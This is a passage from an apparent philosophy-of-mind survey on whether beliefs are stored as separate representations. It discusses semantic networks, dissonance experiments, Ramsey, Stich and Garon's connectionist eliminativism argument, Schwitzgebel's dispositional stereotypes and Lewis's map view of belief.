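Psychologists have also built models that store beliefs separately without writing them as strings of words. Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed the semantic network, which represents memory as points joined by labelled links. Some points stand for concepts, such as *cat* and *paw*. In the version that Ramsey and colleagues describe, each stored proposition has its own point, linked to the concepts it involves. The point for "cats have paws" is linked to *cat*, *paw* and the relation of having.

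To add "cats have whiskers", a programmer creates one new point and links it to the concepts, adding *whisker* if the network lacks it. To remove "cats have paws", she deletes that point and its links. *Cat* and *paw* remain in the network, so "cats have fur" and "dogs have paws" are unaffected. When someone asks the network a question, activity spreads along the links from the concepts in the question until it reaches an answer. The network may answer a question about fur without activating the proposition about paws, so we can tell which stored propositions contributed to the answer. Researchers test such models against the speed and accuracy of people's answers.

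A semantic network also suggests an answer to Egan's point about the telephone. Suppose Henry stores only "I unplugged the phone", and works out that he has unplugged something when the question comes up. Deleting that proposition removes several of his beliefs, though only one of them was stored. Deleting a proposition may also remove no beliefs at all. If someone loses "cats have paws" but still stores "cats are mammals with claws" and "claws grow on paws", they may work out again that cats have paws.

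In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) propose to separate stored beliefs from inferred ones by timing people's answers. Inference takes time, so someone who has stored the number of planets should be quicker to confirm that there are eight than that there are fewer than 127. They admit that speed alone is not decisive, since a stored password may take a while to retrieve after months without use.

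### Evidence from psychology

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend a version of Fodor's view in which psychologists determine what the belief relation is from experiments rather than from everyday sayings about belief. On this view, to believe something is to store a representation that behaves as experiments show beliefs to behave. Their case is therefore only as strong as the experimental evidence for regularities in how people acquire, store and change beliefs.

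Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people often start to believe a claim automatically when they take it in, even if they consciously reject it. They connect this with the "sleeper effect", which Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed in 2004. For example, someone reads a claim in a newspaper she distrusts and dismisses it, but finds it more convincing as time passes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by saying that her memory of the claim becomes separated from her memory of where she read it. This would be good evidence for separate storage, since one piece of information would persist while another faded. They also ask how a mere disposition could grow stronger without being exercised.

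To explain how beliefs change, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely mainly on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it unpleasant to have conflicting beliefs and adjust whichever is easiest to change. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs, a quarter turn at a time, for no purpose. The experimenters then paid them either 1 dollar or 20 dollars to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Those paid 1 dollar later said they had liked the task more than those paid 20 dollars did. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, 20 dollars was reason enough to tell a small lie, but lying for only 1 dollar conflicted with people's belief that they were good, so they came to believe that the task had been fun and that they had hardly lied.

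A second kind of dissonance experiment has a flaw in its design. Jack Brehm (1956) asked people to rank household goods, choose between two they had ranked close together, and then rank the goods again. The chosen item went up and the rejected one went down. Lieberman and colleagues (2001) found a similar shift in patients with amnesia who could not form new conscious memories, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take as a sign that the process is unconscious. But a ranking is a rough measure of what someone likes. Someone who ranks a toaster seventh and a kettle sixth, and then takes the toaster, probably preferred it all along, and a second ranking will tend to reflect that preference even if their opinion never changed. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out this problem in 2010. It applies equally to the patients with amnesia, who could choose and rank according to a stable taste without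 remembering their choice.

Even if the dissonance results were secure, they would give only limited support to the view that beliefs are separate inner sentences. The participants gave ratings, which change by degrees, whereas a sentence is either in the belief box or not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can say that stored beliefs vary in strength, but then much of the explanation depends on those strengths, which a theory without inner sentences could also include.

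Defenders of this view have better evidence that some thoughts have a sentence-like form. In work that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956, people sorted playing cards. Those told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions call for the same pile. If believing that one must make this pile were only a disposition to make it, there would be no obvious reason for the difference. The difference makes sense if the second group had to recognise a spade and then translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart".

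Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) found signs that people can apply a rule of inference without noticing it. Their participants read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The experimenters then showed a 3 too briefly for anyone to see it consciously, which made participants quicker to respond to an 8. An unseen 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. A simple association between the two numbers should work in both directions, so the result fits a process that starts from the "if" part and supplies the "then" part, as Clouseau's system does.

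In both experiments, though, the participants had just read or heard the sentence that guided them. A mind could put its current thoughts into something like sentences and still store its knowledge in a form that mixes everything together. To find out whether people store beliefs separately, one would have to remove a single old belief and see what else was lost, which is easy in a semantic network and very hard in a person. Ramsey and colleagues tried something similar with artificial neural networks, comparing two that had learned the same propositions except for one.

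## The argument from neural networks against separate beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues built their two networks to support the claim that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then people have no beliefs. They argue that common sense takes beliefs to be discrete, meaningful states that help to cause what we do, but that some neural networks can store what a person knows without containing any such states. If the best theory of human memory describes a network of this kind, then nothing in the theory matches what common sense calls a belief. In their view, we should then conclude that there are no beliefs, a position philosophers call eliminativism.

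They did not argue that memory does work this way, and in 1990 they thought it was too early to tell. Anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can accept that if memory works this way, there are no beliefs, and infer that memory must work in some other way. They expected Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who were critics of such networks, to like the argument for this reason. Ramsey (1992) notes in *Belief and cognitive architecture* that Fodor had already defended the reality of beliefs by arguing that thinking is plausibly the manipulation of symbols.

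### The kind of network the argument needs

The networks come from connectionism, an approach that models the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections, like the network in a language model. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a fixed number called its bias, then converts the total into its activation. Input units carry a coded question and output units carry the answer. Connectionists call the units in between "hidden".

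The argument applies only to networks with three features, one of which is that they store information in a widely distributed way. In some simple networks, a programmer assigns one unit to represent dogs and another to represent fur. A strong connection between the two can then count as the network's representation of "dogs have fur", and the programmer could remove it. In a distributed network, each proposition is stored across many weights, and each of those weights also helps to store many other propositions.

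The hidden units must also be hard to interpret as symbols. When training sets the weights, often no hidden unit or small group of them stands for anything we have a word for. Smolensky (1988) proposed in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the numbers in such networks correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Stich (1994) mentions in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* one of Smolensky's networks, in which the pattern for coffee varies with the scenario in which the coffee appears.

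Finally, the network's builders must intend it as a theory of the mind, not merely of how the brain implements one. A description of a computer's circuits and a description of the program it runs can both be true. If a network only showed how neurons carry out operations on sentences in Mentalese, those sentences would still exist at the level of the program, and so would the beliefs. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought such networks could show no more than this. Ramsey, Stich and Garon therefore restrict their argument to networks that connectionists offer as rivals to theories such as the semantic network.

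### Sixteen propositions in one small network

Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the input units code for an animal and the other eight for a feature, so "Dogs have fur" is encoded as 11000011 00001111. An output close to 1 means "true" and an output close to 0 means "false". Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones using backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the output error. They stopped when the network consistently gave an output above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

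They also tested two propositions that were not in the training set. The network correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales". The table shows these two answers in italics, and a dash marks combinations that were neither in the training set nor among the reported tests.

| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
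| Cats have | true | true | true | *true* | *false* | false | false |
| Fish have | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

If every unit in Network A connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases, which together store everything it has learned. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units, and "Cats have fur" switches on six of the same units. Both propositions also pass through the same four hidden units, so changing one of the shared weights can alter both answers. In a semantic network, one can ask whether the node for "dogs have fur" contributed to an answer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon think this question makes no sense for Network A, because no part of it specifically represents that proposition.

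The table also suggests why the network can do without sixteen separate states. It can get every answer right by telling fish from the other two animals, telling scales, fins and gills from the other features, and answering "true" when the animal and the feature belong together. Nothing shows that Network A learned exactly this rule, but something like it would explain how it could answer correctly about cats' legs. People may know some things about animals in this way too. But Henry could not have used a general rule to work out that his car keys were in the refrigerator, so there is less benefit in storing facts like that together.

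They made Network B by repeating the training with one more true proposition, "Fish have eggs". They found that Networks A and B differ in many places, but could not identify any of the differences as the representation of the new proposition. In a semantic network, the addition would be easy to point to. They also imagine training further networks on slightly longer or shorter lists. These networks would all store the information that dogs have fur, but in connectionist terms they would have nothing in common that supports a generalisation. We ordinarily expect people who believe that dogs have fur to be alike in a way that helps to predict them.

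The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks that had learned the same sixteen propositions might also differ in many places. A better test is whether someone could add the new proposition to Network A itself. The list of input codes shows that this is possible, because the code for eggs switches on two input units that are off for all sixteen original propositions, and an input unit that is off has no effect on the output, whatever its weights. Someone could adjust the four weights leading out of one of these units until "Fish have eggs" produced the same hidden activations as "Fish have scales". The network would then output "true" for the new proposition, and its outputs for the original sixteen would not change. Restoring the four weights would remove the new proposition.

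Even so, these four weights are not a separate belief about fish. They make the network treat having eggs exactly as it treats having scales, so it would also classify "dogs have eggs" as false. They also produce the right answer only together with other weights, which the network uses for the original propositions too. So it can be possible to add and remove a proposition separately even though most of what produces the answer is shared with other propositions.

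### Looking for the missing states

Some critics objected that Network A is a toy, and several, including Dennett, doubted that such a network could ever handle thousands of propositions, let alone hundreds of thousands. Developers also train language models by backpropagation, and these models can answer questions about an enormous range of facts, so that doubt no longer holds. Critics also pointed out that Henry can learn where his keys are from a single remark, whereas Network A would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues reply that they are defending only a conditional, so they "win by default" if memory is nothing like their network. Their reply is logically correct, but the conditional would be much less interesting if nothing worth calling a memory could satisfy its "if" clause.

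A more serious objection is that the network may store its propositions separately in some unnoticed way, as a word processor does with sentences scattered across a computer's memory. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concede that they cannot rule this out, and that finding such a system would seriously undermine their argument. They think it is up to the critic to show that one is likely. That was reasonable in 1990, but researchers can now try to change single facts in a trained language model, so they can investigate the question experimentally.

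Other critics suggested that the separate states might be patterns of activation in the hidden units. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. If these values are treated as coordinates, each proposition has its own point in a four-dimensional space. The authors answer that a belief lasts much longer than such a pattern. The network produces the pattern only while it is processing the proposition, and it can have only one pattern at a time, whereas people have many beliefs at once.

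This reply is convincing about standing beliefs, but Egan sees no reason to explain standing and occurrent beliefs in the same way. The pattern of activation might explain a belief while it is in use, and the weights and training history might explain the belief that remains when the pattern has gone. She points out that theories like Fodor's do not treat all beliefs alike either. The objection that a network has only one pattern at a time also applies less well to a language model, which keeps its activations throughout a conversation.

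Another proposal, similar to one suggested by the philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson, is that the lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry, and Network A is likewise always disposed to produce a certain pattern when presented with "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues accept that these dispositions last, but deny that they can act separately. Clouseau may have used his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel, but in the network, they say, the same weights underlie all the dispositions, so it makes no sense to say that one disposition contributed to an answer and another did not.

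This is their best reply, because it concerns what beliefs do as well as where they are. But Network A is a poor test of the difference, since it answers one question at a time and never uses one stored proposition as a premise for another. Only a network that can reason could have anything like Clouseau's two routes to a conclusion.

### Causes without separate parts

Egan also denies that a representation needs its own part of the network to have effects. Ramsey and colleagues move from the claim that no distinct part represents a proposition to the claim that the representation of that proposition cannot play a causal role. Egan objects that they give no argument for this step. One is needed because two causes can share a carrier while only one of them affects the result. For example, signals from two stations reach a radio through the same aerial and move the same electrons, but only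 the station the radio is tuned to affects the sound from the loudspeaker. A radio, however, has a tuned circuit that separates the signals, and someone who thinks that a network's beliefs are separate causes should be able to say what separates them in the network.

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, take the argument to rest on the idea that if some units and connections are active, then everything they encode is active too, and they present a network as a counterexample. Egan describes a very simple distributed network of theirs in which one can add or delete a single representation. A defender of the original argument can ask whether the part that one adds or deletes is distributed, or whether the distributed part is separate. The same doubt applies to the four weights for fish eggs, which are separate because they lead out of an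 input unit that no other proposition uses, but which depend on a hidden layer that every proposition uses.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test of whether a belief caused an action. The belief was a cause if the agent would not have acted without it, so applying the test doesn't require finding the belief in the network. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich illustrates the test with someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. He would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but he would still have called without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects that the test fails when a person has two sufficient reasons, as the woman with the umbrella did. If Clouseau relied on his belief about the train but could have relied on his belief about the hotel instead, the test wrongly implies that the first belief was not a cause.

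Clark's test is also hard to apply to a network because one has to decide what the network would have been like without the belief. Leaving a proposition out of training may not prevent the belief, since Network A classified "Cats have legs" as true without having been trained on it. But one could hardly remove the proposition from the trained network without first knowing how the network stores it.

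In a later book, *Associative Engines*, Clark denied that common sense must treat beliefs as straightforward causes. Stich reports that Clark largely accepted Dennett's view of what a believer is. To exclude lookup tables and remote-controlled bodies, Clark added that a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving that concept. Stich doubts that his cat could judge that it has misapplied a concept, but his family would not agree that the cat has no beliefs.

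Clark was also answering Martin Davies, who had reached a conclusion close to that of the 1990 argument, but for different reasons. Davies (1991), in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, found an apparent tension between connectionism and our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers. On Stich's account, Davies held that if someone has the concept of a dog, a common mechanism must be at work whenever she uses it, and some networks seem to have no such mechanism. Clark replied that having a concept is a collection of skills, which need not have anything in common inside the head. This is plausible for everyday purposes, since we credit a child with the concept when she can recognise dogs, talk about them and remember that they bite, without asking whether she uses the same mechanism each time.

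Smolensky had supplied much of the picture of networks that the argument relies on, but he defended belief by disputing the claim that networks with the same belief share nothing that connectionist theory can describe. A simple version of this defence treats all the weights and biases of a network like A as the coordinates of a single point in a 73-dimensional space. The points whose networks answer "true" to "Dogs have fur" form a region. If a network has no hidden units, with input **x**, weights **w** and bias *b*, it answers "true" whenever **w** · **x** + *b* exceeds a fixed threshold, so the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Networks A and B both lie in the region for "Dogs have fur", however different their individual weights are. This is a real property of the weights, and it lasts when the network is idle. But it amounts to the network's disposition to give a certain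 answer, and it does not show whether the stored information about dogs and fur played any part in the answer to some other question.

Another reply, from Corbi's *Classical and Connectionist Models* (1993), is that common sense treats beliefs as only partly discrete. We say that someone acted on one belief and not another, but a belief explains an action only against a large background of other beliefs, desires and skills, and a big enough change in that background would change what the belief is. Networks might have this moderate kind of separateness if they consist of partly independent modules and can usually store something new with small adjustments. Corbi adds that a representation in a network could be active to a greater or lesser degree. Allowing for degrees seems closer to ordinary talk about motives than an all-or-nothing answer, since people often say that they went to the office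 *mainly* to see a colleague. But Corbi does not show how to measure the degree of activity in an actual network, and Network A has no modules.

### Eliminating beliefs and revising our account of them

If human memory did turn out to resemble Network A, common sense would be wrong about something, but it would not follow that there are no beliefs. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, and concluded that it had never existed when later chemistry had no place for it. Ptolemy was also badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus and Galileo gave a better account of the same planets. Physicists likewise still believed in temperature after they identified it with the average kinetic energy of molecules. To get from a false theory of belief to eliminativism, one has to show that beliefs are more like phlogiston than like planets.

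It is easy to confuse showing that something does not exist with finding out what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* describes a 1965 article in which Richard Rorty seemed to hold both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. These claims conflict, because if sensations are brain processes, they exist. In the same way, someone who discovers that the belief about the car keys is a disposition spread across millions of connections has found out what the belief is.

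Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding when a change of theory eliminates something. They propose looking for anything in the new theory that we could identify with the old entity, and they admit that the result will be a judgement call. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to accept that much of our common-sense view of belief is wrong and still say that the word "belief" refers to some inner state that carries information. Ramsey and colleagues object that by this standard phlogiston exists too, since we could say that it is oxygen and that earlier chemists were wrong about its properties.

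A year later Stich called this reply to Lycan a mistake. He had come to think that there is often no fact about whether a term from a badly mistaken theory refers to anything. He suggests imagining that the claims of a theory you accept turn out to be false one after another, and asking at each step whether its central term still refers to something. In his experience, most people stop having a clear intuition as the errors accumulate. He thinks such intuitions are the only evidence for theories of reference. He concludes that if common-sense psychology is as wrong as eliminativists believe, the statement that there are no beliefs is neither true nor false.

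Stich's doubts about reference do not affect what the networks show about storage. Two psychologists could agree about every weight in Network A and still disagree about whether it has no beliefs or has beliefs that are not stored separately. The second description seems better as long as ascribing beliefs to people still helps us predict what they do. Chemists gave up phlogiston because they had no further use for it, but someone who accepted Network A as a model of memory would still need to know whether a traveller believes that the train will be late. Van Gelder, in *Not The Mind's New Science?*, treats connectionism as evidence for choosing between Fodor's view of belief and views like Dennett's. On that approach, a network without separate states would be evidence against Fodor's account of belief, but not against the existence of beliefs.

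The argument provides two tests for whether a network, including a language model, has separate beliefs. The first is whether the network has a lasting state for each proposition, which it can gain or lose while its other states stay much the same. The second is whether that state can be active in one episode and idle in another where it would have been enough to produce the same result. A pattern of activation that vanishes after each question fails the first test. A disposition in the weights can last as long as the network does, but to pass the second test it would have to contribute to some of the network's conclusions and not to others that it could equally well have supported.

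## Belief as a pattern of dispositions, a map or a set of compartments

If human memory turned out to work like Network A, some philosophers would not need to change their account of belief, because they never expected to find a separate state for each belief. Eric Schwitzgebel (2019), in *industrial grade realism about beliefs*, compares believing something to having a personality trait. An extravert enjoys parties, likes meeting new people and talks a lot in company, and nobody thinks she must also have a switch in her head set to "E". David Lewis compared a person's beliefs to a single map, though he thought his own had once been divided, so that he used one map in some situations and a conflicting one in others.

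### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, builds his theory on what he calls a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the stereotype includes going to the fridge when one wants a beer, feeling surprised if there is none, and being ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. Someone with all of these dispositions has the belief, and someone with none of them lacks it. In between, it is more accurate to describe someone as having the belief the more of the dispositions she has and the more central they are to the stereotype. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even silently agreeing with a sentence is not enough, because people sometimes agree with sentences they do not understand.

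These dispositions hold only if all else is equal. Suppose Joe is stingy with his beer and tells a thirsty guest that he has none. He still believes it is there, because he would fit the stereotype again as soon as the guest left. His departure from the stereotype is harder to explain away if his fridge is full of Budweiser and he does not think Budweiser is a kind of beer. He would go to the fridge for a Budweiser but sincerely deny that there was any beer there. Schwitzgebel thinks it is vague whether Joe believes there is beer in the fridge, and that a theory of belief should allow it to be vague.

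His best-known example of such an "in-between" belief is Juliet, a white philosophy professor described in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel 2008). Juliet has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But on the first day of term her black students never look bright to her. A clever remark surprises her more from a black student than from a white one, and a black job applicant has to do more to convince her that he is capable. She matches the stereotype for believing in equality in what she says and consciously judges, but not in her surprise, her first impressions or her hiring. Schwitzgebel concludes that it is not quite right to say either that she has the belief or that she lacks it. He thinks that once we know all her dispositions, there is nothing further to find out about whether she believes it.

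Describing Juliet as 70 per cent confident that the races are equal would be a mistake, because someone with that degree of confidence would hedge when she spoke, and Juliet doesn't.

Some philosophers would say that Juliet believes what she says. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, calls this view intellectualism and discusses Tamar Gendler's argument for it, which starts from the claim that beliefs change as soon as the evidence does. A visitor on a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon will stop saying that she is safe if the staff tell her the glass is cracked, but she trembles even if they tell her it is sound. Gendler concludes that only what she says expresses a belief. Marley-Payne answers that what people say can also be slow to respond to evidence. A student may have to read a proof several times before he accepts that there are different sizes of infinity.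 And some evidence affects only what people do, as when a baseball fielder sees the ball leave the bat and runs to the right spot, though he could not say where it will land. This seems right, and it leaves no good reason to count only Juliet's words, or only her reactions, when deciding what she believes.

### Cynthia's beer

In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues against an "industrial-strength" representationalist, who holds that believing something normally requires a stored representation with exactly that content. On this view, the representation is either present or absent, and people act by retrieving some specific representations and leaving closely related ones alone. Schwitzgebel attributes the view to Fodor and to Eric Mandelbaum. Mandelbaum replied to an earlier published version of the description that it was fair, apart from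 some quibbles.

Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the fridge door, that at least three bottles of Lucky Lager are there, and that there is something cheap to drink in the usual place. If her belief can vary in nine respects, such as brand, number and location, with ten possibilities for each, there are 10⁹ versions of it. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, calls the difficulty of saying which of these beliefs caused her to get up the Problem of Causal Specification. An industrial-strength representationalist has to hold that it was exactly one, or exactly 37, or some other definite set. Schwitzgebel finds this as absurd as supposing that there is one precisely correct sentence stating the cause of the First World War.

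A representationalist can reply that there may be a fact about which representation Cynthia used even if we have no idea what it was. Discovering it would not show that our ordinary explanations are wrong. If a red Fiat hits a wall, it is still true that a car hit the wall, and if Cynthia retrieved "there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door", she still got up because she thought there was beer. This answers the worry that we could explain her action correctly only by luck, but it does not make it any more plausible that her brain contained that sentence and retrieved it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, are representationalists themselves and think that people store information in many forms, including images. Cynthia might have pictured the fridge door with the bottles in it, in which case none of the sentences is the right one. But then one can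 ask which features of the picture she used, which raises the same difficulty again.

A related problem is which of these near-duplicates Cynthia stores when she is not thinking about beer. The usual answer is that she stores a few core beliefs, perhaps only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, and that the others are tacit because she could derive them quickly. Schwitzgebel objects that we do not already believe everything we could derive quickly. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, but hardly anyone believed this before doing the sum.

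Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum proposed to separate stored beliefs from inferred ones by timing people's answers. Schwitzgebel doubts that this could work for Cynthia, because her response time also depends on how long she takes to understand "beer" or "Lucky Lager". An experimenter could choose words that people read equally fast, but the remaining differences would probably be small and open to several explanations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also admit that any scientifically respectable representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". They are willing to say that ordinary people are often wrong about whether someone believes something, or that the question has no simple answer. This position is consistent, but it means that a theory of stored representations is not much of a guide to what we ordinarily mean when we say that Cynthia believes there is beer in the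 fridge.

### A name that fades

Beliefs can also come and go gradually, which seems hard to explain if each belief is a representation that is either present or absent. Suppose you had a friend at university called Konstantin. Twenty years later you can recall his name only with effort, and after another twenty you might pick it out of a list but fail to correct someone who calls him Konrad. It is hard to say when you stopped believing that he was called Konstantin. People also gain beliefs gradually as they learn. *Gradual Belief Change in Children* (Schwitzgebel, 1999) argues that young children must often be somewhere between understanding and not understanding that other people can have false beliefs, and that psychologists who test them tend to overlook this.

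Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that storing a representation is different from having access to it, and that access comes in degrees. The name could be stored throughout, but you might retrieve it easily or with difficulty, in many situations or only in a few, and for speaking as well as for recognising. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by testing whether you can recall the name unaided, complete it from the first letter or pick it from four options.

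Ludwig's lecture slides, *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, report Schwitzgebel's response, which uses the example of a student who slowly forgets a passage in the Chinese philosopher Mengzi. Schwitzgebel argues that if people ever lose representations, there must be a moment when this one disappears. This objection is weak, because the moment could pass unnoticed or the trace could decay by degrees. He argues more convincingly that if the former student sincerely says she has no idea what the passage says, and can hardly ever recall it, it would be odd to insist that she still believes it merely because some trace remains.

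Moore and Botterill more or less accept this. They say that having a representation does not settle what a person "really" believes, which can be vague. But they object that Schwitzgebel treats very different cases alike. You have lost access to Konstantin's name, whereas Juliet has conscious beliefs about equality and also, they think, some lower-level state that affects her reactions without being available to consciousness. Schwitzgebel can describe the difference, since a list of names would help you but not Juliet. However, he cannot explain it without saying something about what goes on inside the two of you. Representationalists offer differing explanations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that someone like Juliet has two contradictory beliefs in separate stores, and that she uses the egalitarian one for speech and conscious planning.

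### Explaining an action by a disposition

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that dispositions cannot cause actions in the way that beliefs do. A fragile glass does not break until something hits it, and a disposition to fetch beer has no effect without some mental event, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist might say that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, which McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, calls its causal basis. For a fragile glass, this would be some feature of its structure. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if the causal basis of a belief is a state of the brain, it will vary so much from one person to another that no useful generalisations will hold of it. If it is a mental representation, they argue, the dispositionalist has accepted representationalism.

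The comparison with the glass shows very little, because a stored representation also does nothing until something activates it, and a pang of thirst could send Cynthia to the fridge on either view. The argument about causal bases is more serious, but it does not rule out that Cynthia's dispositions have the same kind of basis as Network A's disposition to accept "Dogs have fur". That basis was a set of weights and biases that also stored all the network's other propositions. Someone could describe these weights in psychological terms, as storing what the network knows about animals, without finding a separate representation of that one proposition.

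The question remains whether a disposition explains an action or only redescribes it. In a comedy by Molière, a would-be doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Saying that Cynthia went to the fridge because she is disposed to go there when she wants beer would be equally unhelpful. But the stereotype for believing there is beer in the fridge includes much more than this one disposition. If she went because she believed there was beer in it, she would have been surprised to find none, and would not have gone to the shop instead. The explanation also rules out others, such as that she went out of habit or to look for milk.

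A 1990 example from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit suggests how such an explanation can be causal without identifying the cause. Water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. Particular molecules broke the glass, but we explain the crack by the water's temperature, because at that temperature it was almost certain that some molecules or other would strike hard enough. Cynthia's belief may likewise explain why she got up because, given the belief and her thirst, it was almost certain that something in her brain would get her to the fridge.

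This kind of explanation doesn't help with Alice, who wanted to send e-mail and to see her assistant, and could do both at the office. Before she left home, she had all the dispositions that go with believing she could do each there. If she went only to see her assistant, those dispositions don't show it. A dispositionalist has to either look for some difference in what she thought as she set out or deny that there is always a fact about which reason she acted on.

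Moore and Botterill object more generally that most beliefs have no typical effects at all. Socrates drank from the cup even though he believed it contained hemlock. If two people believe that it is half past six in the morning, one may get up to catch a train while the other stays in bed. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena makes hardly any difference to what most people do. Moore and Botterill conclude that a belief is information, and that what people do with it depends on everything else in their minds.

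Schwitzgebel can meet part of this objection by pointing to dispositions to think and feel. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will infer that he died on an island and will be surprised to read that he died in Paris. Schwitzgebel can also build desires into the conditions, as when he says that Cynthia will go to the fridge *if she wants a beer*. But wanting a beer partly consists in being disposed to go where one believes there is beer, so belief and desire are each explained in terms of the other. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that even a behaviourist can avoid this circle by defining mental states together, provided that she refers to the causal bases of dispositions. Schwitzgebel doesn't need this remedy because he isn't trying to define belief in non-mental terms. But he has to accept that a stereotype can never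 be a complete list of dispositions, and that we recognise a match partly because we already understand what the belief is about.

How much remains in dispute depends on what representationalists mean by a stored representation. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, says if they mean whatever gives Cynthia the right dispositions, they agree with him but are using misleading language. If they mean something more definite, they are relying on an unproven hypothesis about how the brain works. He thinks the hypothesis that the brain stores beliefs as separate sentences is probably false, but there are other hypotheses they could adopt.

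### One map for everything

Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that a belief is a map by which we steer. Lewis ("Reduction of Mind", 1994) and David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson (*Philosophy of Mind and Cognition*, 1996) took up the idea that one map-like structure carries everything a person believes. On this view, a person believes whatever is true according to the map. Lewis thought the plural "beliefs" was misleading, and compared having beliefs to having the mumps or the blues.

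An ordinary map shows how this could work. On a map of England, the positions of two dots represent the fact that York is north of London, without a separate piece of ink for that fact. Each dot also helps to represent how far its town is from every other town, so a map of 100 towns fixes the distances between 4,950 pairs with 100 dots. Moving one dot changes 99 of these distances, so no one can change just one fact on the map. This fits Egan's remark that nobody loses exactly one belief. If Henry's map no longer shows his keys in the refrigerator, it also no longer shows anything metal on that shelf.

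A map in Cynthia's brain of her kitchen, with four bottles in the fridge door, would make the near-duplicate belief ascriptions true without storing any of those beliefs separately, so nobody would need to decide which are core and which are tacit. The map would also be a real structure that guides her to the fridge. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson add that maps can explain some of Fodor's evidence for inner sentences. Anyone who can draw a church north of an inn can draw the inn north of the church, just as Fodor points out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.

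People seem to have something like maps in their heads. Moore and Botterill mention London taxi drivers, who have to learn a vast network of streets, and Marley-Payne describes a woman who finds her way around Brussels by picturing its layout, much of which she couldn't put into words. But these examples concern places, and they don't show that the same map also contains a taxi driver's beliefs about Napoleon, or about the smell of coffee, which Moore and Botterill think is stored in yet another form.

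Maps also have difficulty with indefinite beliefs. If Henry believes that his keys are either in the refrigerator or in the car, an ordinary map has to put them in one place or the other. Lewis could avoid this because he described the content of a person's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, meaning all the complete ways things might be that fit what she believes. The set is like a stack of maps. Some maps in Henry's stack show the keys in the refrigerator and the rest show them in the car, and he believes whatever is true on all of them. But anything that follows from what he believes is also true on all of them. It is true in every possible world that 112 is not divisible by 3, so on this account Henry believes it whether or not he has worked it out, and he believes every other theorem of arithmetic too.

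If beliefs form a map, it sometimes makes no sense to say that someone acted on one belief and not another. A driver who wants to reach the station turns north at the church. His map shows that the station is north of the church and that the church is south of the station, but it makes no sense to ask which of these beliefs he acted on, because the same two marks represent both. A map theorist can therefore agree with Schwitzgebel that most of the questions about what moved Cynthia have no answer. But the driver used the part of his map that shows the church and may not have used the part that shows the harbour. If people consult their maps one region at a time, Inspector Clouseau could have caught the butler by consulting the part about the hotel and not the part about the train.

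This does not help with Alice, because the computer and the assistant are in the same office and so in the same part of her map. The map theorist could say instead that she acted on only one of her two desires. That seems a natural description, but it places the difference in what she wanted and leaves her beliefs undivided. And if a person's whole map guides everything she does, then even Clouseau's two beliefs do not act separately. We can only ask whether he would have accused the butler if his map had been different. This is Clark's test again, and it fails when either belief would have been enough on its own.

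### Nassau Street

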